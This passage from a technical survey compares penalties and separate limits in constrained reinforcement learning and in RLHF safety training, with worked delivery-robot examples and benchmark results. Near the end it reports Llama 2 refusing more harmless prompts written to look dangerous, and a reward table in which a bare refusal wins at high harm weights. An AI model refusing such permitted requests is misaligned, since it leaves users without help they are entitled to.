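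If only one policy is optimal at $K^\star$, it has to be the best constrained policy, so both formulations yield the same policy. For the delivery robot, they both yield the middle route when the limit is exactly 2% and the weight is between 25 and 100. They also yield the same policy when the robot must never collide and the weight is above 100.

When the trade-off between return and risk is smooth, every limit has a penalty weight that yields the same policy. In the earlier example of a robot that can exceed its safe speed by $x$, the extra reward is $x$ and the collision probability is $x^2$. With a limit of $d$, the best excess is $\sqrt{d}$, so the curve of best returns has no straight parts. A limit of 1% allows an excess of 0.1, and a penalty weight of 5 leads to the same speed. Many tasks with continuous controls may be closer to this example than to the three routes.

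### A route that no penalty selects

Now suppose the middle route pays 6.5 instead of 8, and the company does not want its robot to choose at random. The middle route is still the best single route within the 5% limit, because the long route pays 6 and the short route collides too often. For a penalty to select the middle route, two conditions have to hold:

- To beat the long route, $6.5 - 0.02K > 6$, so $K < 25$.
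- To beat the short route, $6.5 - 0.02K > 10 - 0.10K$, so $K > 43.75$.

No weight meets both conditions. As the weight rises, the robot switches directly from the short route to the long one at $K = 40$. Geibel and Wysotzki's search, which considers only fixed policies, would return the long route and miss the extra 0.5. The duality gap is also no longer zero, because the lowest sum in step 1 is 8, at $K = 40$, while the best fixed policy within the limit earns 6.5.

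If the robot could choose at random, it would not need the middle route. Taking the short and long routes equally often leads to collisions in 5% of deliveries and earns 8 on average. The example therefore matters only if the designer has a reason to rule out random choices. Szepesvári gives several, including accountability, reproducibility and the difficulty of explaining random decisions to the people they affect.

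Ruling out random choices also makes the problem much harder to solve. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one limit. No known algorithm for an NP-hard problem has a running time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. With two limits, even checking whether any deterministic policy meets both is NP-hard.

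Szepesvári explains the second result, from a 2000 paper by Eugene Feinberg, with a road map. Each of the $N$ junctions is a state, each road out of a junction is an action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it leaves its home junction. An upper and a lower limit on the discounted return can together force it to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. Under a fixed policy, this happens only if the agent comes home every $N$ steps, having visited every other junction once. Checking whether such a tour exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a classic hard problem.

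Ordinary decision problems, by contrast, have efficient algorithms. If a quick calculation could turn every constrained problem over fixed policies into an ordinary one of similar size, those algorithms would solve all these hard problems efficiently.

### What a single reward can express

The designer could also make the robot take the middle route at 6.5 without a collision penalty, by rewarding that route with 1 and the others with 0. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that any fixed policy based on the present state is optimal for some reward function. But the designer must already know the policy to write that reward, so the robot has nothing left to learn.

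Skalse and Abate therefore use a stricter definition, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies as the task does, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy and have to choose among imperfect ones. They prove that if any reward on the same states and actions can reproduce a ranking based on several returns, then a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. Except in degenerate cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets, no weighted sum can reproduce the ranking that comes from maximising one return while keeping another above a threshold.

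If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and a new reward ranks individual episodes in the same order as the old one, the new return is the old return rescaled and shifted. A designer therefore can't turn a return into its exponential utility, a risk-sensitive objective, by rewriting the reward at each step.

Their requirement is strict, because a designer who trusts the algorithm to find the best policy doesn't need the reward to rank bad policies correctly. Szepesvári's argument concerns only the best policy, so it is harder to reject on these grounds.

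Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences instead of policies. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can represent all goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues prove that, if the discount factor can vary from step to step, this is true of a preference over random outcomes exactly when the preference meets five conditions. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences behave when an outcome is delayed by one step.

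Limits on expected cost violate one of the standard axioms, independence. It requires that if A is better than B, then a mixture of A with some third option is better than the same mixture of B with that option. Under the 5% limit and the original rewards, the middle route is better than the short one, which breaks the limit. Now mix each of them half and half with the long route:

| Policy | Reward | Collision probability |
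|---|---|---|
| Half middle, half long | 7 | 0.01 |
| Half short, half long | 8 | 0.05 |

Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with the short route is now better. Bowling and colleagues show the same kind of reversal in a small two-step problem.

The limit also violates continuity, which here requires some mixture of the middle and short routes to be exactly as good as the long route. Mixtures within the limit earn at least 8, compared with 6 for the long route, and all other mixtures break the limit, so none is exactly as good as the long route. In their example for continuity, Bowling and colleagues mistakenly treat an outcome as violating the constraint, although their table shows that it satisfies it.

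One can take these violations as evidence against single rewards or against limits. If every collision does the same harm, it is strange for the value of avoiding one to depend on how the robot makes its other deliveries, and a fixed penalty per collision is the more consistent goal. But for a company whose licence permits five collisions per hundred deliveries, the value of avoiding one does depend on the other deliveries.

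### Adding the multiplier to the state

All these impossibility results assume that nothing is added to the state. In the three-place problem, an agent that remembers its last few steps could repeat the sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2, spending exactly a third of its time in each place without choosing anything at random. The agent only needs a record of what it has done, which state augmentation provides.

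Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the Lagrange multiplier as that record. For the delivery robot, the method works as follows:

1. Add the multiplier $\lambda$ to what the robot observes.
2. During training, try many values of $\lambda$ and give the robot the reward $r - \lambda(c - d)$. It learns the best route for each value, which changes at 25 and at 100 as before.
3. When training is over, set $\lambda$ to 0 and let the robot make a batch of deliveries.
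4. Update $\lambda$ from the measured collision rate, as in Lagrangian training.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for as long as the robot is in use.

The multiplier now records how far the robot has gone over its limit. When the multiplier passes 25, the robot switches to the middle route until the average has recovered, so it alternates between the two routes like the Lagrangian learner. Here, though, the robot switches as part of its deployed behaviour, without having to learn anything new.

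In the three-place problem, the augmented policy switched as soon as the multiplier passed the switching point, while an ordinary Lagrangian method needed roughly 8,000 more episodes to change its behaviour. During those episodes the multiplier grew too large, which made the temporary violations worse.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet the limits with probability one. The average reward falls short of the optimum by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $\eta$ is the step size for the multiplier and $B$ is the largest possible difference between the cost of one step and the limit. For the delivery robot, $B$ is 0.95. A step size of 20 gives a bound of about 9, which is useless because the best reward is 8.75. A step size of 0.1 lowers the bound to 0.045, but the multiplier then takes 200 times as many updates to reach 25.

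In a larger test problem, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. The agent trained with the method met all four requirements in all 100 test runs. The method was not compared with any alternative on this problem.

Including the multipliers in the state makes the learning problem larger, because the agent has to learn good behaviour for every multiplier value and each further limit adds another multiplier. If a designer divides each multiplier into 100 levels, three limits make the number of states a million times larger. Someone also has to keep measuring the constraint cost after training, which is hard when violations are rare. As with the Lagrangian learner, only the average cost over many batches meets the limit.

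Szepesvári suggests a different remedy, changing the multiplier quickly and the policy slowly, which is the reverse of what RCPO and most other methods do. In a problem with one state and two actions, only the slower-changing quantity settled at its best value. A slowly changing policy therefore oscillated but ended at the right random mixture of the two actions. Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of this approach.

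### Adding the cost so far

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the cost so far to the state instead. They leave the reward unchanged while this cost is at most $c_{\max}$. At the step where it first exceeds $c_{\max}$, they subtract $\lambda$ times the whole cost so far from the reward, and at each later step they subtract $\lambda$ times the new cost. They divide each penalty by $\gamma^t$ to cancel the discounting.

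With a maximum total cost of 4 per episode and step costs of 3, 2 and 2, the penalties are 0, $5\lambda$ and $2\lambda$. An episode that stays within the maximum is not penalized, whereas an ordinary penalty would apply to every unit of cost. An infinite $\lambda$ rules out all violating episodes. This suits an electric car that must not run out of charge before it reaches its destination, because the right action depends on how much charge is left.

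Infinite penalties are awkward to analyse, however. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces them with differences of a potential that depends on the accumulated cost. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel when these differences are summed over time. But the potential keeps growing as violations accumulate, so the final term doesn't vanish and acts as a penalty.

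A small change to the penalty connects the method to CVaR. If the agent pays only for the excess over the maximum (0, $\lambda$ and $2\lambda$ in the example), it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\ C - c_{\max})].$$

The second expectation is the one in the CVaR formula, with $c_{\max}$ in place of $t$. If it is at most $\beta$, the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes is at most $c_{\max} + 20\beta$. A reward on an augmented state can therefore enforce a CVaR limit, though the designer still has to search for the best threshold.

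Jiang and colleagues prove that for every $\lambda$, the resulting policy is best for some limit $\beta$. An ordinary penalty has the same property. With a weight of 10, for example, the delivery robot takes the short route, which is optimal for a limit of 10%. A designer usually starts with a limit and needs a weight that produces the best policy for it, but ties can still prevent this.

*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024), the later version of the work, illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses among three paths. Two paths have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The expected cost may be at most 4, and each path must have a probability of at least 0.1. An ordinary penalty with weight $\lambda$ makes the third path best once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5. If the penalty applies only to violating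 episodes, $\lambda$ needs to exceed only 1. Jiang and colleagues count the smaller weight as an advantage of their method.

Both penalties lead to the same policy, which takes the lower-cost path 80% of the time and earns 4. Its expected cost is 3.4, although the paper gives 3.8. A policy that takes the lower-cost path half the time would earn 5.5 at an expected cost of exactly 4, but neither penalty produces it. The cost so far describes a single episode, while the limit applies to the average over all episodes. For a policy to meet such a limit exactly, the record has to contain information about the limit, as the multiplier does.

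### Adding a budget

McMahan's record is a budget, the expected cost that the agent may still incur. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also a new budget $b_{s'}$ for every state $s'$ that might come next. These choices must satisfy

$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \le b,$$

where $b$ is the current budget. An ordinary algorithm then maximises the return over the choices that remain. When the middle route pays 6.5, a budget of 0.05 rules out the short route, so the robot takes the middle one, which no penalty could select.

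Budgets can also replace random choices. Suppose the robot sees the parcel's number before it picks a route, and half of all numbers are odd. It can assign a budget of 0.10 to odd numbers and 0 to even ones, which averages 0.05. It takes the short route with odd-numbered parcels and the long route with even-numbered ones. This earns 8 on average, the same as choosing between the two routes at random, but anyone can check afterwards that the robot followed the rule.

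The method requires a model of the transition probabilities. In a state with 100 possible successors, the agent has to choose 100 budgets at once, and McMahan shows that even this single step is NP-hard. Rounding the costs to a grid makes the computation manageable when there are only a few limits, but the policy may then exceed each limit by a small tolerance. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the bound on computing time by at least two with one limit and by at least eight with three.

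## Experiments that compare penalties with separate safety criteria

The best policy under a safety limit is often also the best policy under a penalty in the reward, if the penalty's weight is well chosen. Experiments can show whether a learning algorithm finds that policy and how often it violates the constraint during training.

The results of these experiments depend heavily on the penalty weight and risk limit the experimenter chooses. Suppose an experimenter trains one delivery robot with a penalty weight of 10 and another with a 5% limit on collision risk. The penalised robot takes the short route and collides in 10% of deliveries, so penalties look unsafe. With a weight of 50 and a limit of 2%, both robots take the middle route, and the two designs look equivalent.

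### What a fair comparison needs

An experimenter can avoid this problem by training with several penalty weights and several safety limits, and comparing the returns of policies with similar levels of constraint violation. Both designs should also use the same violation measure and the same prior information, such as recordings of past violations. In the navigation experiment by Marchesini and colleagues, only a penalty used the richer measure, so its success is weak evidence about whether the measure belongs in the reward or in a separate criterion.

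The experimenter should also give both designs the same number of training runs to find good settings, including ordinary ones such as the learning rate, because each penalty weight tried takes another run. Violations should be counted both during and after training, as Ray and colleagues recommend.

Comparisons also need enough training runs that chance is unlikely to explain the results. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms 20 times on each of eight tasks. With two runs per algorithm, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean score above and below the mean. This fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs had, by chance, such similar scores that their interval was narrower than the one from all 20.

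### Correcting an action before the agent takes it

Neither design by itself prevents violations while the agent learns. Penalties and multipliers affect what the agent learns from a violation, but they don't block the action it is about to take. An agent that must avoid even its first violation needs prior knowledge of what causes one and a mechanism that uses this knowledge to change its actions.

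Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built such a mechanism and called it a safety layer. It is a simple safety filter that learns its model from data. Let $c(s)$ be the quantity to keep low, such as the temperature in a data centre, and $C$ its highest allowed value. A small neural network $g$ estimates how strongly each part of the action $a$ affects that quantity:

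$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

If the prediction for the next state $s'$ is above $C$, the layer replaces the action with the closest one that keeps the prediction at $C$:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top a - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, must stay below 0.9, and moves each step by a tenth of the velocity the agent chooses. If the agent chooses a velocity of 1, the predicted position is 0.95. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.05/0.01 = 5$ and a corrected velocity of 0.5, which takes the ball to 0.9.

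This formula handles only one active constraint at a time, which is enough if the nearest wall is the only danger. It also accounts for only the next step, so the agent must still be able to avoid the violation one step beforehand. Dalal and colleagues set $C$ slightly inside the true boundary to leave room for braking.

Dalal and colleagues tested their safety layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them a ball follows a moving target, and in the other two a spaceship flies to a target between walls. Leaving the allowed region or touching a wall ended the episode. All agents used the DDPG learning algorithm, either alone, with the safety layer, or with a penalty for every step spent near a boundary. The penalty was fixed at 1 in the ball tasks and 1,000 in the spaceship tasks, but they tried six widths for the penalised zone, from 0.08 to 0.23.

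With the safety layer, no evaluation episode ended in a violation in any of the 40 runs (ten per task). With the penalty, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every penalty width, and no width was best across tasks. The layer also sped up learning because episodes no longer ended early. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target.

The experiment is good evidence for the safety layer but weak evidence against penalties. The spaceship earned 1,000 for reaching the target, so a single step in the penalised zone cancelled out that reward. At its widest, the zone covered 46% of the corridor. The penalised agents ended up with highly negative returns, and a smaller penalty might have worked better.

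The layer also had information that the penalised agents lacked. Its network had trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and any episode that reached a boundary ended there. The count of zero violations does not include violations in those episodes. An operator would have to cause new violations to train the network unless it already had old logs. The experiment did not include a method with a limit on expected cost, so it doesn't compare that design with penalties.

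### Handing control to a recovery policy

A one-step prediction does not help when a mistake causes a violation much later. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a safety critic, a network that predicts the discounted probability of a future violation. A task policy maximises the return and ignores safety. Whenever the critic's estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy that only tries to reduce the risk acts instead.

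The critic's discount factor and the threshold determine how early the recovery policy takes over. If a crash is certain in five steps and the discount factor is 0.8, the critic's value is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. This exceeds a threshold of 0.3, so the recovery policy takes over. At six steps the value is about 0.26, so the task policy keeps control.

When the recovery policy steps in, the task policy learns as if its own proposed action had led to the result. It can then learn that proposing an unsafe action only sends the robot back to safety and brings no reward. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

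Before the main training, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded examples of violations. They produced these violations on purpose, for instance by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to lift a block without toppling the objects next to it, they supplied 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 were enough for good results. Performance was much worse without the recordings.

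The comparison covered six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. Four of the other methods put a weighted penalty on the safety critic's predicted risk, and three of these adjusted the weight to meet a limit. A fifth subtracted a constant from the reward at each violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues included it for its "surprising efficacy and simplicity" and tuned its weight separately for each task, as they did for the adjustable penalties. The experiment can't rank constant penalties against adjustable ones, because the adjustable ones also had the safety critic and the recorded violations, which the constant penalty lacked.

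Every method was tuned for, and judged by, the ratio

$$\frac{\text{successes so far} + 1}{\text{violations so far} + 1}.$$

By this measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation. On a real surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images, it was about three times better, but each method had only three runs.

The ratio counts violations during training, which many comparisons omit, but it rewards inactivity. An agent that never moves scores 1, while one with 500 successes and 600 violations scores 0.83. The ratio also excludes the violations in the recordings. The block-lifting task provides better evidence because the best version of Recovery RL had both the most successes and the fewest violations on that task.

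In that task, the penalty methods' results depended strongly on the penalty weight, whereas Recovery RL worked over a range of thresholds. Recovery RL's violations usually happened when the recovery policy was already in control. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor in such cases.

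### One fixed weight in 24 settings

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019 together with their argument for constraints. It has since grown into Safety-Gymnasium, which is the source of several of CRAX's tasks. Tomilin and colleagues also prefer constraints, citing Roy and colleagues (2022) for the view that designers often find it easier to express the behaviour they want through constraints than through the reward.

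CRAX runs its simulations on graphics processors, which makes large comparisons practical. Its eight tasks include driving to goals past hazards, pushing a block, running under a speed limit and crouching under a low ceiling. Each task has three levels of difficulty, giving 24 settings. Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm ten times per setting and called a policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25.

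One of the algorithms, PPOCost, subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight of 1 in every setting. The table compares it with plain PPO and six constrained methods. "Best" is the number of settings in which a method earned the highest return among safe policies.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe settings | Best | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 3 | 2 | 1,244.7 |
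| PPOCost | fixed weight of 1 | 12 | 1 | 418.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusts a multiplier | 23 | 2 | 25.3 |
| PPO-PID | adjusts it with a PID controller | 19 | 1 | 26.5 |
| P3O | penalises the excess over the limit | 17 | 8 | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | restricts each policy update | 20 | 6 | 32.5 |
| CRPO | alternates between reward and cost | 14 | 3 | 36.3 |
| PPOSauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 | 480.5 |

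Counting safe settings exaggerates some differences and hides others. PPO-PID failed in five settings but never exceeded the limit by more than 1.5, which matters little for a method that aims for a cost of exactly 25. PPOCost had an average cost of at least 33.8 in the settings where it failed. In the rest, it was often far more cautious than necessary, with a cost of about 1 in the speed-limit task. The same penalty weight was too small in some settings and larger than necessary in others, as with Tessler and colleagues' six robots.

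PPOSauté shows that a constrained method is not necessarily safe. It adds the budget to the state and also gives the agent a fixed penalty once the budget is used up. With the default penalty of 1, it often behaved much like plain PPO. Larger penalties sharply reduced its costs in the block-pushing task but led to negative returns. A designer who uses this method therefore still has to tune the penalty.

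Meeting the limit often reduced the return, sometimes drastically. In the easiest version of the goal task, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9, compared with 36.6 and 100.4 for plain PPO. In the easiest version of a reaching task for a robot arm, PPO-Lagrangian's return was about half that of plain PPO. At the hardest level of another task, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four feet off the ground. Five of the constrained methods met the limit there, but their returns were between 0.0 and 0.1. PPOCost had a return of 17.5 and a cost of 115.8, so neither approach produced walking that was both safe and useful.

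### When an agent fails to solve its own problem

PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than PPOCost in seven of the 12 settings where PPOCost was safe, and less in the other five. In the easiest version of a task where the robot circles a point without leaving its arena, PPOCost earned a reward of 103.8 with a cost of 11.9, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 89.9 with a cost of 25.3.

A policy with a cost of 11.9 also satisfies a limit of 25, so the best policy under the limit must earn at least 103.8. PPO-Lagrangian didn't find that policy, so the comparison doesn't show that the penalised problem has a better solution.

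PPOCost failed in a similar way on a task that involved pushing a block to a goal. At the easiest level, it earned a reward of 26.9 with a cost of 150.8, while PPO-Lagrangian earned almost the same reward, 26.6, with a cost of only 17.6. Ignoring discounting, the PPO-Lagrangian policy has the higher penalised return at any penalty weight above about 0.002. PPOCost used a weight of 1, which already favoured the safer policy, so the failure can't be explained by the weight, although a larger one might have helped.

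Ordinary settings can matter more than the choice between the designs. Tomilin and colleagues varied PPO's clip, which restricts how far one update can change the policy. In the same block-pushing task, lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 25.3 to 81.2 at nearly the same cost. Plain PPO earned 64.5 with the default clip, less than PPO-Lagrangian with the lower one, so the difference between the default versions doesn't measure how much the constraint reduces return.

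Across all tested settings of PPO-Lagrangian in this task, the return ranged from 4.7 to 81.2, while the cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.2. The cost limit kept safety steady as other settings changed, which a fixed penalty is not designed to do. But the tuning experiments did not include PPOCost, so they do not show how much its cost would have varied.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Its costs followed the limit in every task, and lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the return much more than raising it to 35 increased the return. They did not vary the penalty weight in the same way. The two designs came closest in cost on the easiest reaching task, where PPO-Lagrangian's return and cost were both 21% higher than PPOCost's, so that comparison favours neither design.

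Even plain PPO stayed below the limit in three of the 24 settings, so differences between the algorithms in those settings reflect how well they learn the task, not how they handle a constraint.

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four constrained methods exceeded the limit on average during training at the easiest level. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods in five of the eight tasks, but it had the largest excess in nearly every task. PPO-PID exceeded the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian in every task where either method exceeded it, which fits PPO-PID's purpose of reducing oscillations. In the speed-limit task, three of the four methods exceeded the limit during training, although all four met it at the end. This measurement did not include PPOCost either.

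### When the limit is zero

A policy can meet the CRAX limit of 25 and still violate the constraint in every episode. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that such a limit makes no sense if any violation is a catastrophe, and set it to zero. This is a problem for Lagrangian methods because the measured cost can never fall below zero, so the multiplier can never decrease. In effect, the agent has a penalty whose final weight depends on the multiplier's starting value, the step size and the length of training.

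Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is an established trust-region method. When no policy close to the current one meets the cost limit, CPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as possible. With a limit of zero, this can happen for much of training, and the agent may learn to avoid hazards by not attempting the task.

SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve at least a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction, 75% in the experiments by Wagner and colleagues. If an update could lower the average cost by at most 4, it must lower the cost by at least 3, and the algorithm uses the remaining freedom to improve the return. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version approaches the lowest possible cost and then the best return at that cost. The practical version mixes two update directions, one for reward and one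 for cost, and has weaker guarantees.

They compared it with ten constrained methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs per method. In the two tasks below, a simulated robot either drives in circles within an area or passes hazards to reach goals. Each cell shows the share of episodes without a violation, then the average return.

| Method | Circle task | Goal task |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99%; 7.5 | 68%; 2.4 |
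| PPO-Lagrangian | 86%; 8.7 | 47%; 2.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81%; 13 | 79%; 0.11 |
| RCPO | 90%; 11 | 85%; 0.0 |
| CPO | 99%; 0.96 | 86%; −1.5 |
| FOCOPS | 96%; 8.4 | 34%; 6.5 |

In the circle task, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and had almost eight times the return. In the goal task, no method came close to the limit of zero. The safest of the eleven methods avoided violations in 88% of episodes, with a return of −2.5. SB-TRPO had a positive return but violated the constraint in about a third of its episodes. If a violation would be catastrophic, none of these policies is acceptable, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use.

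One of their measures, the "safe reward", counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. This discourages achieving high returns unsafely, but when an episode's return would be negative, a violation raises the score to zero. The two separate numbers in the table don't have this problem.

Wagner and colleagues also gave the other methods a limit of 15. In the easier tasks, these methods became much less safe without earning substantially more. In the harder ones, their returns rose modestly, but they became clearly less safe. The experiment did not include an agent with a fixed penalty or evaluate safety during training. The other methods used a software library's default settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

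### Why the results conflict

The constant penalty failed in Dalal and colleagues' tasks, did surprisingly well in Thananjeyan and colleagues' tasks, and gave mixed results in CRAX. Differences in tuning probably explain much of this variation. Thananjeyan and colleagues searched for a good weight in each task, whereas Dalal and colleagues tried one penalty size per task and Tomilin and colleagues used a single weight in all 24 CRAX settings. The poor results therefore show the risk of choosing a weight without a search, but not how well a penalty works once its weight has been tuned.

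The tasks also differ in what happens after a violation. In the experiments with the safety layer and the recovery policy, a violation ended the episode. Termination therefore acted as a penalty on every agent, including those without a safety method, and limited each episode to one violation. In most CRAX tasks, the robot continues after a violation, and costs can reach several hundred per episode. A penalty that works well alongside termination may be too weak without it.

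The measures also favour different methods. CRAX's count of safe settings favours algorithms that keep the average cost just below 25, even if violations are frequent. The ratio of successes to violations includes no cost limit, so it does not reward an algorithm for holding the cost at a chosen level. A method designed to keep the average cost at 25 may work as intended and still score very badly on the share of episodes without a violation.

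The evidence for correcting actions is less mixed, but it doesn't show whether a penalty or a separate criterion works better, because a safety layer or recovery policy can protect an agent with or without a penalty in its reward. The designer still has to decide how cautious the protection should be, by choosing how far from the boundary a safety layer begins correcting actions or how much predicted risk triggers a recovery policy. The risk threshold is itself a limit on a separate criterion, applied to each action instead of to the average over episodes.

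## Learned violation measures in language model training

A sensor can detect a robot's collision but not whether a chatbot's answer would help someone commit fraud. People have to judge that, and they can't judge every answer a model produces during training. Developers therefore train a second model to predict people's judgements and use its score as the violation measure.

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on scores learned from people's preferences. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and the whole answer is one action. An episode then has a single step, so its reward is also its return. The formulas below omit the term that developers usually subtract from the reward to keep the model from drifting too far from the one they started with.

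### How a model learns to score harm

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers labelled an answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They also compared answers to the same prompt, separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply ranks as more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

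The harmfulness comparisons train a cost model, which gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $C(x,y)$. The score has to predict which answer people will find more harmful:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ more harmful than } y_2) = \sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2 between two answers' scores corresponds to a predicted probability of 88% that the higher-scoring answer is the more harmful one. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them. Comparisons alone can't determine which score separates safe answers from unsafe ones, so Dai and colleagues also used the safe and unsafe labels, and trained their model to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below.

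Over three rounds of training, the cost models ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs the same way the crowdworkers did, and gave 85% to 96% of answers a score with the correct sign. Part of the error comes from the labels, because crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.5% of the time. Agreement was only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference instead of separate ones for helpfulness and harm. This supports collecting the two judgments separately, but a designer who does so can still combine the two scores in the reward.

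Safety models are least accurate when two answers are close in safety. In Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), the safety model picked the answer annotators preferred in 94.3% of pairs when they had rated it significantly better, but in only 55.3%, slightly above chance, when they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure.

A cost model can also respond to the wrong features of an answer. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested the Safe RLHF cost model on a novelist's question about picking a lock. The answer said that one can't realistically do it without a lockpick and should call a locksmith, but the cost model rated it unsafe. It gave the same rating to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's sensitivity to keywords, which may also let through harmful answers that avoid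 the usual words.

They also blame the comparisons. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the pressure to rank one harmless answer above another can push its score above zero, into the harmful range. A model could avoid this by giving all the harmless answers different negative scores, but Pandit and colleagues dropped the comparisons and trained a classifier on safe and unsafe labels. It agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. Dai and colleagues had tried using a classifier's output as the cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm. Both results may hold, because a good classifier can give nearly the same score to a slightly harmful answer and a very harmful one, which gives the policy little indication of how to improve.

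### Three answers to one request

Suppose a user asks how to get into a relative's email account. The table lists three possible answers, with scores from 0 to 1 for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$. The harm is $1-s$, and the last column subtracts it from $h$ with a weight of 0.5.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| General explanation and lawful options | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
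| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The instructions get the highest score although they are by far the most harmful. They score higher than the refusal at any weight below 1. The general explanation is best for weights between about 0.71 and 3, and the refusal is best above 3. The designer has the same problem as with the delivery robot, but now has to decide how much one score should count against the other when neither has natural units.

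### Switching between the scores

The Llama 2 reward uses one score at a time:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Developers tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe answers. If the email request has a tag, only safety determines the score, so the bare refusal scores highest, with 1. The general explanation gets 0.9, and its greater helpfulness adds nothing. Without a tag, the instructions score highest. Their safety score of 0.2 is above the threshold, so they receive their full helpfulness score of 0.9.

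The formula uses tags and a threshold in place of a penalty weight. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored below 0.15. At those rates, nearly half of the unsafe answers to untagged prompts would be rewarded for helpfulness alone. For these prompts, the formula can also reward an answer flagged as unsafe more than a safe but useless one. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 receives 0.14, while a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 receives 0.05.

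To evaluate the finished models, Meta collected about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. Three annotators rated each answer, and a majority vote decided whether it was a violation. Llama 2-Chat had violation rates comparable to or lower than those of the other chatbots, including ChatGPT. The models differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the switching rule.

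A second experiment kept the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and raised the safety data from none to about 100,000. Safety scores improved, and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. The model also refused more harmless requests. These refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

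### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe-completions, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. One scorer rates how well an answer complies with a written content policy, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance. Another rates helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

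$$r = h \cdot s$$

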